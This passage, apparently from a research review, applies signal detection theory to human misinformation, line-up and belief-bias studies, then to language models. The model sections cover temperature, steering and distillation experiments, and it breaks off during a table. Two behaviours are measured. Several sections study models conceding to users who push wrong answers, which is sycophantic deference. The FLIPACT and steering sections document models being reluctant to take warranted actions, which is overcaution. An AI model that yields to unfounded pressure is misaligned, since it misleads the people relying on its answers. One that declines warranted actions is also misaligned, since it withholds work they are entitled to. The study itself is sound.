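| Original item and new item | 75% | 72% |

If the suggestion had erased the memory of the hammer, misled people should have done worse on the second test too, because they would have had to guess between the hammer and the wrench, but they did almost as well as people who had not been misled.

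Accuracy could fall to 37% even if the suggestion made nobody forget the hammer. Suppose that 44% of people remember the hammer and the rest guess, which gives the 72% correct in the group that wasn't misled. Suppose also that 70% of the misled group remember reading about a screwdriver. Those who remember only the screwdriver choose it, and half of those who remember both tools trust the written account over their own memory. Then 28.6% of the misled group choose the hammer because they remember it (.44 × .65) and another 8.4% choose it by guessing (.56 × .30 × .5), for a total of 37%.

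Loftus, Schooler and Wagenaar replied in *The fate of memory* (1985) that the new test could miss a partial loss. Someone with a weakened memory of a hammer might choose the suggested screwdriver over it, yet still remember enough to choose the hammer over a wrench. Later evidence suggests some real impairment, though much less than the original test implied. Payne, Toglia and Anastasi (1994), in *Recognition performance level and the magnitude of the misinformation effect in eyewitness memory*, combined 44 experiments that had left the suggested item out of the test, and found about 72% correct among misled people and 76% among those who were not misled. With two options, d' is √2 × z(proportion correct), so this is a drop from about 1.0 to 0.8. Belli, Windschitl and colleagues (1992), in *Detecting memory impairment with a modified test procedure*, found impairment when several days had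 passed between the event and the test but not when the delay was short.

In *Misleading suggestions can impair eyewitnesses' ability to remember event details* (Lindsay, 1990), the experimenter left the suggested details as possible answers but removed the reason to trust them, by truthfully telling participants that any answer they remembered from the later account was wrong. People who could easily tell the two sources apart avoided the suggested details. When the sources were harder to tell apart, people still reported those details, so they had confused what they heard with what they saw rather than just going along with the experimenter.

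### Giving the removed-option test to a model

A researcher could run the same test on a language model with questions that have one right answer, A, and two similarly plausible wrong answers, B and C. The model first answers each question in a fresh conversation, choosing between A and B on some trials and between A and C on others. In the pressure condition, the user says the answer is B, and the model makes the same two kinds of choice.

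Suppose the model picks A over B 80% of the time when there is no user, and A over C equally often, but picks A over B only 45% of the time after the user has urged B. The result for A against C helps to explain the drop. If the model still picks A over C 79% of the time, it can evidently still tell the right answer from a wrong one, and the user's remark has affected only its treatment of B. If it picks A over C only 60% of the time, d' for that pairing has fallen from 1.19 to 0.36, and the conversation has made the model worse at telling right answers from wrong ones even where the user has expressed no view.

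The impairment would be in how well the model uses its knowledge during that conversation. The model wouldn't have forgotten anything in the human sense, because a user's message doesn't change the parameters that store its knowledge, and the same question in a new conversation would get the old answer.

B and C should swap roles across questions so that the suggested answer isn't always the more tempting one, and the order of the options should vary. The questions should be hard enough that the model doesn't score near 100%, because a partial loss could go unnoticed there, which was the objection to the human version. The experiment also needs to be large, because with 200 questions in each condition, the standard error of the difference would be about four percentage points, about as large as the difference in the human studies. Asking the same questions in both conditions would reduce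 that error.

The test can't distinguish a lowered threshold from all-or-none deference. A model that accepts whatever the user urges has nothing to accept once B is removed, so it falls back on its own evidence and does as well as before. The test also can't show how the model responds to users who are right, because removing the suggested answer would remove the correct one. It would have to accompany an experiment with both correct and incorrect suggestions. The researcher could also easily adapt Lindsay's warning by telling the model that every suggestion in the conversation is wrong and checking whether it still picks B.

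### Police line-ups

Lindsay and Wells (1985), in *Improving eyewitness identifications from lineups*, staged a theft in front of students and compared simultaneous line-ups, where the witness sees everyone at once, with sequential ones, where the witness sees one person at a time and decides about each before seeing the next. Sequential presentation cut identifications of the culprit from 58% to 50%, and of an innocent suspect from 43% to 17%.

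A stricter threshold can't explain that result. If identifying the suspect is the positive response, d' rises from 0.38 to 0.95. A threshold shift that cut false identifications to 17% would have cut correct ones to 28%. But the advantage shrank as more experiments were done. In *Seventy-two tests of the sequential lineup superiority effect*, Steblay, Dysart and Wells (2011) reported that witnesses picked the culprit from 52% of simultaneous line-ups and 44% of sequential ones. The estimated rates for picking an innocent suspect were about 9% and 6%, respectively. The researchers compared the procedures by the ratio of correct to false identifications (H/F), which rose from 5.8 to 7.7 and made the sequential line-up look clearly better, but d' calculated from the same rates is about 1.4 for both.

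Wixted and Mickes (2012) objected to H/F in *The field of eyewitness memory should abandon probative value* because it usually goes up when witnesses become more reluctant to pick anyone. In *Receiver operating characteristic analysis of eyewitness memory*, Mickes, Flowe and Wixted (2012) used witnesses' confidence ratings to trace the ROC curve for each procedure. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham note that this reversed the earlier conclusion, with simultaneous line-ups now performing better.

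Wells, Smalarz and Smith (2015) objected in turn, in *ROC analysis of lineups does not measure underlying discriminability and has limited value*. A line-up also contains fillers, people the police know to be innocent, and a witness who picks one makes a mistake that harms nobody in the line-up. ROC analysis counts this the same as picking no one. A procedure can therefore produce a better curve by diverting wrong guesses from an innocent suspect to the fillers, even if witnesses remember the culprit no better.

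Suppose 40% of witnesses recognise the culprit, and 60% of the witnesses who recognise nobody pick someone anyway. If the police show them only the suspect, the hit rate is .76 and the false-alarm rate is .60, so d' is 0.45. In a fair six-person line-up, only a sixth of the guesses land on the suspect, so the hit rate is .46 and the false-alarm rate is .10. This raises d' to 1.18, although the witnesses' memories are the same.

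Wixted and Mickes replied that courts need to know which procedure best separates guilty suspects from innocent ones, whatever the reason, and that the quality of the witness's memory is a separate, theoretical question. Both sides seem right about different questions. An ROC curve measures how well the whole procedure, including the line-up, sorts suspects. In *Identifying the Culprit* (2014), the US National Research Council regarded ROC analysis as an improvement on a single ratio but didn't recommend either kind of line-up over the other.

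### Believable conclusions

People are more willing to call an argument valid if they believe its conclusion. "All flowers need water; roses need water; therefore roses are flowers" is invalid, but many people accept it. Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983), in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, reported these rates of acceptance:

| Conclusion | Valid arguments accepted (H) | Invalid arguments accepted (F) | H − F | d' |
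|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believable | .89 | .71 | .18 | 0.67 |
| Unbelievable | .56 | .10 | .46 | 1.43 |

By the H − F measure, people reason much better about conclusions they find unbelievable than about those they find believable. Psychologists spent decades explaining this difference, often by suggesting that people accept believable conclusions without much thought and check the others.

In *Assessing the belief bias effect with ROCs*, Dube, Rotello and Heit (2010) argued that a conclusion's believability mainly changes people's willingness to answer "valid", rather than their ability to tell valid arguments from invalid ones. People judged arguments and rated their confidence, and the resulting ROCs were curved. Comparing accuracy by H − F, the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate, assumes straight ROCs, so it can show a difference in accuracy where there is none. Points for believable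 and unbelievable conclusions fell on much the same curve.

The d' values in the table still differ by a factor of two, so replacing H − F with d' doesn't remove the effect. A single ROC curve can pass through both pairs of rates if evidence is about 1.7 times as spread out for valid arguments as for invalid ones. But some curve will always fit two points, so only the confidence ratings can show whether this one is right.

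Klauer and Kellen (2011) replied, also under the title *Assessing the belief bias effect with ROCs*, that curved ROCs from ratings don't rule out all-or-none models. A person who has definitely detected that an argument is valid may still give different confidence ratings on different trials, which alone can bend the curve. The objection applies equally to graded ratings from a language model. Dube, Rotello and Heit answered in *The belief bias effect is aptly named* (2011) that Klauer and Kellen had considered only some of the available data, and that the full set still favoured curved ROCs.

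*Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* (Trippas, Kellen and colleagues, 2018) reanalyzed 22 experiments with 993 participants. Believability had no general effect on how well people distinguished valid from invalid arguments, which supports Dube and colleagues' main conclusion. However, the curves weren't consistently lopsided, so unequal variance is a poor general explanation for differences like the one in the table. The analysis also supported earlier findings that belief does affect discrimination in some people, so an average effect of zero can hide people who reason more carefully about conclusions they dislike.

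### Training people to spot false news

The closest human precedent for training a model to resist pressure is a set of online games meant to "inoculate" people against misinformation, by giving them a weak dose of manipulation so that they recognise it later. In *Bad News*, the best known, players spend about 15 minutes building a following as a creator of fake news, and learn six manipulation techniques, including emotional language, impersonation and conspiracy theories. *Go Viral!* is a similar game about COVID-19 misinformation that takes about five minutes.

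Early evaluations focused on false headlines. In *Good News about Bad News* (Basol, Roozenbeek and van der Linden, 2020), about 200 people judged 18 fake headlines before and after playing the game *Bad News* or an unrelated one. Those who played *Bad News* became better at spotting the manipulation. Participants also rated true headlines, but the paper left those ratings out.

Modirrousta-Galian and Higham obtained the ratings for true and false headlines from five published papers on the two games, including this one. They treated true headlines as signal trials and each point on the seven-point reliability scale as a threshold. They measured discrimination with the area under the ROC curve and the threshold with the index B″D, which runs from −1 to 1 and is higher when people are more inclined to call headlines false. The table shows the average change from before to after, in standard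 deviations.

| | Played a game | Controls | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.08 (p = .61) |
| Readiness to call headlines false | 0.57 | 0.16 | 0.41 (p = .01) |

The controls played *Tetris* or nothing. Players became more sceptical than controls but showed no reliable sign of getting better at telling true headlines from false ones. In the data from Basol and colleagues, the area under the curve went from .73 to .75 among players and from .70 to .71 among controls.

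The largest of the original studies did find better discrimination, with the area under the ROC curve rising from .88 to .91 in 13,564 players. But it used only five headlines. The researchers had invented the three false ones, while the two true ones had been widely reported, so players had little reason to doubt those before or after the game. Extra scepticism could therefore lower belief only in the false headlines. One *Go Viral!* experiment also found an improvement a week later, but the *Tetris* players improved too, probably because the follow-up headlines were easier.

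Earlier researchers were reassured that belief in false headlines usually fell more than belief in true ones. A threshold shift alone can produce that pattern. Someone who accepts 95% of true headlines and 50% of false ones, and then raises the threshold to midway between the average true headline and the average false one, will accept about 80% and 20%. Belief in false headlines falls twice as far as belief in true ones, with almost no change in d'.

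### The games' designers reply

Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025), in *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, reached the opposite conclusion. The team, which includes one of the creators of *Bad News*, reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants, using a model that estimates discrimination and bias together. Both games and short videos improved discrimination, and neither made people generally more sceptical.

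This body of evidence is much larger, and it can't be dismissed for failing to separate the two quantities. The main reservation, which Stafford raises in *Helping people spot misinformation*, is that all 33 experiments came from one extended research group. If the experiments share a flaw, such as false headlines with unrealistically obvious signs of manipulation, adding more of them won't remove it. Stafford still considers the result a reason to think better of inoculation.

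The critics have also run new experiments. An earlier study of 1,002 people in India had found an unusually large gain from *Bad News*, 0.45 standard deviations, but all participants saw one set of headlines before the game and another after it. *Re-examining the bad news game* (Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2025) repeated the study with 150 Indian participants and swapped the headlines for half of them. Neither discrimination nor bias changed reliably. The order of the headlines doesn't quite explain the earlier gain, because participants who saw them in the original order didn't improve either. Each test had only two true headlines, which makes any individual's score very rough, and the sample was too small to rule out a slight benefit.

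Two of the three researchers had written the 2023 reanalysis, so independence is a problem on this side too. Seabrooke and colleagues also list a replication by another team, in which 353 Canadian undergraduates became more sceptical after the game but did not discriminate any better.

Interventions other than games can also increase scepticism. Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024), in *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, tested fact-checks, media literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation on 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. These measures reduced belief in false claims but also made true claims seem less credible.

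Researchers also disagree about how much it matters if these interventions lower belief in true headlines. Leder, Schellinger and colleagues, whose team includes both creators of the game *Bad News*, call warnings about this effect hyperbolic in *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions* (2024). They argue that someone who rates a true headline 6 out of 7 instead of 6.5 still believes it. They also cite British research in which belief in false news predicted regional vaccine uptake but belief in true news did not.

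Seabrooke and colleagues note that most people see far more true news than false, so a small shift in threshold can cause many errors. Suppose a reader has a d' of 1.68 and an unbiased threshold (c = 0), and 95 of every 100 stories are true. Raising c to 0.25 would lead the reader to reject about seven more true stories and accept 0.3 fewer false ones. On a test with equal numbers of true and false stories, the same shift would lower accuracy by less than a percentage point.

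### What happens when people get feedback

Leder and colleagues also added feedback to the end of the games. Players judged a few extra headlines and learned whether they were right, with a warning against excessive suspicion if they had rejected a true one. In a laboratory experiment with 321 people, some played *Bad News* with feedback and some without. A week later, those who had learned only whether their answers were right rated false headlines 0.35 lower than the group without feedback, and true headlines 0.47 higher, in the units of the statistical model. A threshold shift can't explain this result, because it would move both ratings in the same direction.

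The in-game results were similar. In *Harmony Square*, where players spread disinformation in a peaceful town, the original version lowered ratings of false headlines by 0.38 points and of true ones by 0.36. In the version with feedback, ratings of false headlines fell by 0.19 and ratings of true ones rose by 0.77. Discrimination, measured by the area under the curve, improved by 0.39 standard deviations. In three versions of *Bad News* with feedback, the gains were smaller, at 0.06, 0.06 and 0.19, and one of the 0.06 gains could easily have been due to chance. Players used the versions with and without feedback at different times and were not randomly assigned to them, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

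It wasn't clear from this whether people needed the game. In *An Inductive Learning Intervention to Improve News Veracity Discernment*, Modirrousta-Galian, Seabrooke and colleagues (2026) tested training without it in three experiments with 1,135 people. The trained group studied headlines labelled true or false, then classified more headlines and learned after each one whether they were right. They weren't taught any rules. On new headlines, the trained group discriminated true from false 0.24 standard deviations better than the control group.

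The training also made people more inclined to call headlines false, by 0.43 standard deviations. Modirrousta-Galian and colleagues attribute the larger figure to the wider scale of the bias index, but that can't be why, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale. In the third experiment, the area under the curve was .78 for trained people and .74 for controls, and most of the benefit came from rejecting false headlines. When the researchers contacted people from the second experiment a month later, the improvement had disappeared.

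A supplementary experiment kept the headlines but removed the labels and feedback. Discrimination didn't improve, but people still became more sceptical. This suggests that merely thinking about whether news might be false raises the threshold, and that people must find out which headlines are true to get better at telling true from false. The result also fits a likely weakness of *Bad News*, which teaches players to distrust emotional language and so lowers belief in true news that uses it. In an analysis of 141,208 COVID-19 headlines from reputable outlets, cited by Modirrousta-Galian and colleagues, 52% conveyed negative sentiment and only 18% were neutral.

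### Showing people which words are biased

Another approach is to point to the evidence directly. *Visual Indicators to Increase the Detection of Linguistic Media Bias* (Hinterreiter, 2026) tested six visual markers on 214 people in the United States. Participants first read nine short news statements about Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter. One group saw biased words highlighted in grey, another saw a gauge that rated each statement's bias as low, medium or high, four groups saw other markers, and a control group saw none. Everyone then read six statements about abortion without any markers and clicked on the words they considered biased. Three researchers had marked the biased words beforehand, and choosing one of those words counted as a hit.

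Highlighting raised d' by 0.25 compared with the control group (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.46). People who had seen the highlights found 37% of the biased words, compared with 25% in the control group, and 82% of the words they clicked were biased, compared with 77%. A lower threshold alone would have increased the share of biased words they found, but it would normally have reduced the share of their clicks that were correct. The benefit carried over to a new topic after the highlights were removed.

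The gauge improved a different score, F1, which combines the percentage of biased words people found with the percentage of their choices that were correct. Those figures were 38% and 76% for people who had seen the gauge, but there was no clear gain in d' in the statistical model. Hinterreiter suggests that the gauge taught people how much bias to expect without making them better at recognising it. That would be a threshold shift, which is plausible because the gauge gives an overall level of bias without identifying any biased words.

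The evidence for this contrast is weak, however. Before adjustment for differences between participants, the average d' was 1.20 in the gauge group, 1.28 in the highlighting group and 0.96 in the control group. With only about 30 people in each group, one effect can be statistically significant and the other not, even when they are nearly the same size. The three researchers who set the standard also disagreed fairly often about which words were biased, so part of the gain may come from participants learning to share the researchers' view of what counts as bias.

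## Experiments that move a model's threshold on purpose

Payoffs changed how readily people reported a faint light or tone, while their sensitivity stayed about the same. If language models behave like the observers in signal detection theory, it should be possible to shift their threshold while leaving their sensitivity about the same. Researchers have tried changing the sampling temperature, warning the model about risk, and directly altering its internal activity.

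### Temperature changes the answer being judged

To choose each word, a language model scores every possible next word, divides the scores by a number called the temperature, T, turns the results into probabilities, and picks a word at random according to those probabilities. At a low temperature the model picks the most likely word nearly every time, and at a high temperature it picks unlikely words more often. Because temperature changes the probabilities but not the underlying scores, it looks like a threshold control.

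Cacioli tested this idea on three small models: Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Base, which was not trained to follow instructions. Each model answered 8,000 factual questions at seven temperatures from 0.1 to 2.0, giving 168,000 answers in total. The signal trials were the questions a model got right, and the noise trials were the ones it got wrong. The evidence was the average log-probability of the words in the answer, and an answer counted as a positive response if that average exceeded a cutoff. If temperature moved only the threshold, c would change but the area under the ROC curve would stay the same.

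Both the area and c changed with temperature. From the lowest temperature to the highest, the area rose by .07 to .15, far more than .016, the largest change Cacioli had decided in advance to treat as negligible. For the base model on trivia questions, the area rose from .75 to .86 and c from −2.51 to −1.43, while the share of correct answers fell from 59% to 34%.

In the human experiments, the payoffs didn't affect whether the light was there. But temperature changes which answer a language model writes, so the same question can be a signal trial at one temperature and a noise trial at another. Many of the extra wrong answers are probably odd strings of words that the model would never have written at a low temperature. Their low probability makes them easy to separate from correct answers, so the area goes up even though the model knows no more than before.

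The change in c is hard to interpret too, because the models never decided whether to accept an answer. Cacioli fixed the cutoffs using the log-probabilities at a temperature of 1. If a lower temperature raises all the log-probabilities, more answers will be above the cutoffs and c will fall.

Cacioli also instructed the models to be cautious. Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral then declined to answer 11% and 8% of the questions, but c changed by at most 0.11 and sensitivity fell by 0.11 to 0.25.

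Warning a model that one kind of mistake is serious is closer to the payoffs used in human experiments, because the item being judged stays the same. In *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, Servajean and Servajean (2026) gave GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 tasks with two possible answers, such as whether a sentence was positive or negative, or whether someone had deleted a "the" from it. Some prompts added that one answer carried a high risk. All three models moved c in the expected direction, becoming less willing to give the risky answer.

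### Is log-probability good evidence?

Cacioli's analysis assumes that an answer's log-probability indicates whether it is correct, but log-probability also reflects how natural the wording is for the model. When Cacioli had the models score the correct answers from the answer key alongside their own wrong answers, the log-probabilities barely separated the two (d_a was about 0). With randomly chosen wrong answers, d_a was between 1.7 and 3.4. Log-probability therefore carries information about correctness, but the fluency of a model's own wrong answers obscures it.

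In the same data, the evidence appeared to have unequal variance. Plots of z(H) against z(F) had slopes of 0.52 to 0.84, compared with about 0.80 in human recognition memory. A slope of 0.52 means that log-probabilities were nearly twice as spread out for correct answers as for wrong ones. Cacioli's explanation is that a model has learned some facts very well and others barely at all, while its wrong answers are guesses of similar quality.

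The exact slopes are doubtful, however. Cacioli also fitted a full unequal-variance model, which should give the same ratio of spreads as the slope. For the base model on trivia questions, the fitted ratio was 1.17 and the slope was 0.78, so the two methods gave opposite results for which answers were more variable.

Later in the year, *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) reanalysed the answers, added those of a fourth model, and grouped the log-probabilities differently. The slopes were now 0.78 for Mistral, 0.91 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, 1.01 for Gemma-2-9B and 1.18 for the Llama base model. Some models still have clearly unequal variance, but which answers vary more depends on the model.

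The reanalysis also corrected a scoring error. The original program often marked correct answers wrong when they were part of a longer sentence, missing 53% of one model's correct answers but only 26% of another's. With better scoring, Llama-3-8B-Instruct discriminated better than Mistral on the area under the curve (.83 against .79) and on d_a (1.35 against 1.12). This overturns Cacioli's earlier conclusion that Mistral needed only a new threshold.

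### Questions with a known amount of evidence

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, avoided log-probabilities by writing questions in which a rule determines the amount of evidence. Their test, FLIPACT, measures whether a model can tell when to act. Each question describes a situation and a tool, and asks whether using the tool is a wise choice. Yes is the positive response. Many of the 1,880 questions belong to groups of four, which combine two tools with two situations:

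| | Humidifier (adds 2 steps of moisture) | Industrial dehumidifier (removes 3 steps) |
|---|---|---|
| Very dry room (2 steps too dry) | Yes, +2 | No, −3 |
| Dangerously wet room (3 steps too wet) | No, −2 | Yes, +3 |

The numbers are evidence scores, which count how many steps closer to normal the tool would bring the room. The dehumidifier would take the very dry room from 2 steps too dry to 5, so its score is 2 − 5 = −3. Yes is correct whenever the score is above zero. Each tool is right in one room and wrong in the other, so a model must consider the state of the room as well as what the tool does. Language models supplied the facts about each tool, but the rule determined the correct answers.

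For each model, Dong and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve to the share of Yes answers at each score, s:

P(Yes) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(s − τ)))

The slope, a, measures sensitivity, since a steeper curve means the answers depend more on the score. The criterion is the crossing point, τ, which is the score at which the fitted curve reaches 50% Yes. A positive τ means the model is biased against acting.

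But τ also depends on d', so it can't be used interchangeably with c. In these data, τ was almost exactly 3.22 × c/d' − 0.09, so a c of 0.5 gives a τ of about 0.7 if d' is 2, and about 1.5 if d' is 1. A reluctant model that gets better at discriminating will therefore have a τ closer to zero even if its c stays the same.

Dong and colleagues tested 44 open models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. Within a family, larger models were usually more sensitive. Models with a higher a also tended to have a higher d' on three of four other benchmarks about when to act. With step-by-step reasoning turned off, the data gave a precise estimate of τ for 21 models, 18 of which were reluctant to act. Size did not determine the threshold, since τ was +2.18 for one 24-billion-parameter release of Mistral-Small and −1.10 for another. τ also did not reliably predict a model's c on the other benchmarks, so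 a threshold measured on one task may not apply to another.

The models' answers did not actually follow an S-shaped curve. The table shows the median across the 21 models.

| Evidence score | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 | +3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of Yes answers | .14 | .17 | .13 | .40 | .43 | .52 | .46 |

The share of Yes answers jumps between scores of −1 and 0 and is roughly flat on either side. No model answered Yes reliably more often at +3 than at +1. A score of 0 means the tool works in the right direction but goes too far, such as an ice bath for someone who is slightly hot. Models accepted these tools about as often as helpful ones. Their answers depended on whether a tool worked in the right direction, and hardly at all on how much it would help.

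An ideal observer with access to the score would say Yes more often as the score increased. The flat stretches don't rule out a threshold on some internal quantity, because a model's own evidence may not match the rule's score. The questions convey size only through the choice of tool and words such as "slightly" and "dangerously". But the results make τ less meaningful as a position on the scale. In 9 of the 21 models, the share of Yes answers stayed below half at every score, so the crossing point exists only on the fitted curve. Comparing the hit rate on helpful tools with the false-alarm rate on harmful ones is safer than relying on τ.

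### A preference for the word "No"

A model that often answers "No" may be reluctant to use the tools, or may just tend to write "No". To tell these apart, Dong and colleagues reversed the question, for example by asking "Is using the tool a mistake?", so that "No" meant the model would use the tool.

A preference for No raises τ under the ordinary wording and lowers it by the same amount under the reversed wordings. The average of the two τ values is therefore the threshold on the evidence, and half their difference is the preference for No.

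| Model | τ, ordinary wording | τ, reversed wordings | Threshold on the evidence | Preference for No |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-32B | +2.56 | −4.28 | −0.86 | +3.42 |
| phi-4 | +1.45 | +2.93 | +2.19 | −0.74 |

Both models look reluctant under the ordinary wording, but GLM-4-32B mostly answers No whatever the question, while phi-4 still answers against the tools when that requires a Yes. Values of τ beyond 3 are outside the range of the scores, so only their sign is reliable.

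Of the 16 models tested this way, GLM-4-32B and three Qwen3.5 models had a strong preference for No and an evidence threshold close to zero. The other 12 were still reluctant to act after the preference for No was removed.

### Steering, and training a model on its steered copy

Steering means adding a fixed pattern of numbers, called a direction, to a model's internal activity as it produces an answer. Dong and colleagues found a direction for each model by comparing its activity before it answered Yes with its activity before it answered No, whether or not the answers were right. They then used these directions to steer the models on When2Call, a benchmark in which a model must decide whether to call a software tool.

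When Dong and colleagues steered Mistral-Small-24B, its threshold c fell from 0.39 to −0.13. The model called a tool on 55% of examples instead of 37%, and its accuracy fell by three points. Eleven of the 16 models they steered became significantly more likely to act, but only four passed all the checks, including a comparison with other steering directions of the same strength. Dong and colleagues considered only strengths that kept sensitivity (d') within 25% of its original value, which partly explains why sensitivity stayed fairly steady. On two of four further benchmarks, no strength met that condition for Mistral-Small-24B.

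In a second experiment, they trained four models to reproduce the answer probabilities of their own steered copies, a form of distillation. This puts the shift into the models' parameters, so it persists without steering. For comparison, they trained the same models on the correct answers. The table gives results on questions that neither kind of training had used.

| Model | a before | a after distillation | a after correct answers | τ before | τ after distillation | τ after correct answers |
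|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.47 | 0.55 | 1.09 | +2.33 | −2.11 | −0.02 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.75 | 0.73 | 1.22 | +1.88 | +0.86 | +0.18 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.36 | 0.35 | 1.56 | +2.17 | +0.30 | −0.41 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.59 | 0.42 | 1.16 | +3.47 | +0.19 | +0.08 |

Distillation moved τ a long way without a statistically significant change in sensitivity, but sensitivity may still have changed. Mistral's slope fell by more than a quarter, and further tests could rule out a change larger than 0.12 for only two of the four models. Accuracy rose by one to five points.

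Training on the correct answers raised accuracy by 17 to 24 points. It greatly increased sensitivity and brought τ close to zero. The higher sensitivity automatically accounts for only part of the change in τ. For Qwen3-8B, the steeper slope alone would have reduced τ from +2.33 to about +1, but it fell to −0.02. People who learned from labelled headlines also changed in both sensitivity and threshold. The models did not improve consistently on other benchmarks.

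The reversed questions, in which Yes meant not acting, showed that distillation had mostly taught the models to prefer Yes. After distillation, Qwen3-8B chose to act 30 percentage points more often under the ordinary wording but 11 points less often under the reversed wording. A real increase in readiness to act would have raised both figures. There was also some real increase, because on two benchmarks without Yes or No answers, the distilled versions of Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12B moved further towards acting than versions trained only to favour Yes, although the differences were small.

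On other benchmarks, a threshold shift sometimes looked like a change in sensitivity. After distillation, Qwen3-8B's d' rose by 0.72 on QuestBench, which asks whether a problem contains enough information to solve it. The area under the ROC curve, however, fell by .01. If the plot of z(H) against z(F) is a straight line with slope k, lowering c by an amount D changes the computed d' by

2D(k − 1)/(k + 1)

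On QuestBench, k was 1.42 and c fell by 1.99, so the formula predicts a rise of 0.69 in d'. Unequal variance therefore accounts for nearly all of the apparent improvement. On CaT-Bench, where k was 0.80, the formula predicts a fall of 0.13, and d' fell by 0.14. The formula was less accurate on three other benchmarks, where its predictions were off by 0.07 to 0.24.

Lowering a model's threshold for acting helps only if the threshold was too high. When Dong and colleagues steered five models towards acting on five benchmarks, balanced accuracy (the average of the hit rate and the correct-rejection rate) fell in 12 of the 25 cases. When they used 50 labelled examples from each benchmark to choose the direction and strength of steering, it fell in only one. Where a benchmark had a fixed answer word, adding a constant to that word's score worked about as well as steering. A developer who knows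 whether a threshold is too high or too low may therefore be able to correct it without changing the model's internal activity.

### Fear and damaged buildings

After an earthquake, inspectors can mark a building green, yellow or red, with red meaning unsafe. In *FearCaut-Qwen*, Zhou (2026) tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that can read images, on photographs of 65 buildings, 37 of them unsafe. The model marked only 10 buildings red, all correctly. If red is the positive response, its hit rate was .27, with no false alarms.

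Zhou tried to lower the model's threshold by adding a fear direction to its activity. This direction was the average difference in activity between frightening and neutral photographs, after a filter removed images of disasters and damaged buildings. With the fear direction added, the model marked 38 buildings red, 28 of them correctly. Adding a happiness direction barely changed how many unsafe buildings the model identified.

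Under Zhou's rule, a change is a pure threshold shift if c changes by more than 0.10 and d' by no more than 0.10. Steering lowered c by 1.52, from 1.35 to −0.16, but it also lowered d' by 0.49, from 1.52 to 1.03, so the change was not a pure threshold shift. Zhou still describes the mechanism as a shift in the criterion because c changed three times as much as d'.

The model made no false alarms before steering, so its original d' is finite only because of the log-linear correction. If it had wrongly marked just one of the other 28 buildings red, its original d' would have been 1.03, and the change would have counted as a pure threshold shift instead.

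Comparing the steered model with the original model's own ROC curve gives a different result again, with steering doing better than a plain threshold shift. Zhou lowered the cutoff on the original model's probability for red until that model, like the steered one, marked 38 buildings red. Its d' was then 0.53, which corresponds to 25 correct red marks and 13 wrong ones, compared with 28 and 10 for the steered model. The difference of three buildings of each kind is too small to show whether steering helped or harmed discrimination.

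The experiment gives some evidence about where the shift happened. The model first describes the damage and then chooses a colour. Steering only during the description produced 94% of the increase in hits, while steering only during the choice produced 6%. As in the Müller-Lyer illusion, c changed mainly because the evidence reaching the decision had changed. More alarming descriptions alone do not explain the increase, because subtracting the fear direction also made the reported damage more severe on average, yet the model then marked no buildings red.

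The mix of buildings makes the steered model look more improved than it would in many other settings. Macro-F1, a summary score that gives the three colours equal weight, rose from 0.38 to 0.56. Counting only whether the model was right about red, the same hit and false-alarm rates give these accuracies for different mixes:

| Share of buildings that are unsafe | Original model | Steered model |
|---|---|---|
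| 57% (Zhou's test) | 58% | 71% |
| 50% | 64% | 70% |
| 10% | 93% | 65% |

Steering may be worthwhile even in the last row if missing an unsafe building is much worse than closing a safe one. That difference in harm would justify accepting more false alarms, but it wouldn't mean the model had become better at recognising damage.

### How separate are the two measures?

*Represented but misread* (2026) tested more directly whether a model's threshold (c) can move separately from its discrimination (d'), using 72 comparisons between conditions meant to bias the model's answers one way or the other. The conditions mainly affected c. But d' also changed, by 0.14 on average and in no consistent direction, and the change was reliable in 28 comparisons. The separation was clearer in the 14 comparisons where no condition had pushed the answers to an extreme, with c shifting reliably in all 14 and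 d' in only three.

These results justify using d' and c to summarise a model's answers, but researchers still have to check in each experiment whether one stays fixed when the other moves.

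## Experiments in which a user disputes the model's answer

When a user disputes a model's answer, conceding is a hit if the user is right and a false alarm if the user is wrong. Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026), in *Correction or Manipulation?*, put seven models under the same pressure in both situations and calculated d' and c for each model.

### Stable right answers and stable wrong ones

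Basta and colleagues first gave each model about 1,860 questions in law, health, business, computer science, science and mathematics. The model answered each question four times, once at a temperature of 0 and three times at 0.7. Questions that got the same right answer every time were eligible for the set where the user would be wrong, and those that got the same wrong answer every time were eligible for the set where the user would be right. The researchers dropped questions with varying answers so that random variation wouldn't be mistaken for a concession. These made up 14% of the usable questions for the most consistent model and 33% for the least consistent. Each set had at most 150 questions.

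The user then argued for another answer, which was the correct one if the model had been wrong and a fixed incorrect one if the model had been right. There were four types of pressure:

- Plain disagreement, such as "That's wrong. Please change your answer to B." In some conversations the user also claimed to be a student, a manager or a government regulator.
- Authority, such as "I'm a licensed professional in this field."
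- Citation, which names a textbook but doesn't report what it says.
- Persistence, which repeats "No, the answer is B" up to five times.

The user gave no reason for the answer in any of these messages. The first three types came in several strengths, which four people had rated. In most conversations, the user moved from mild to strong over three messages. In a neutral control, the user only asked the model to double-check.

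Two of the models are OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6 Luna Pro, which differ mainly in how much they reason. The others are DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning turned off, Llama 3.3 70B, and three sizes of Mistral's Ministral 3.

| Model | Plain: H | F | d' | c | Citation: H | F | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna Pro | .40 | .03 | 1.63 | 1.08 | .70 | .14 | 1.58 | 0.28 |
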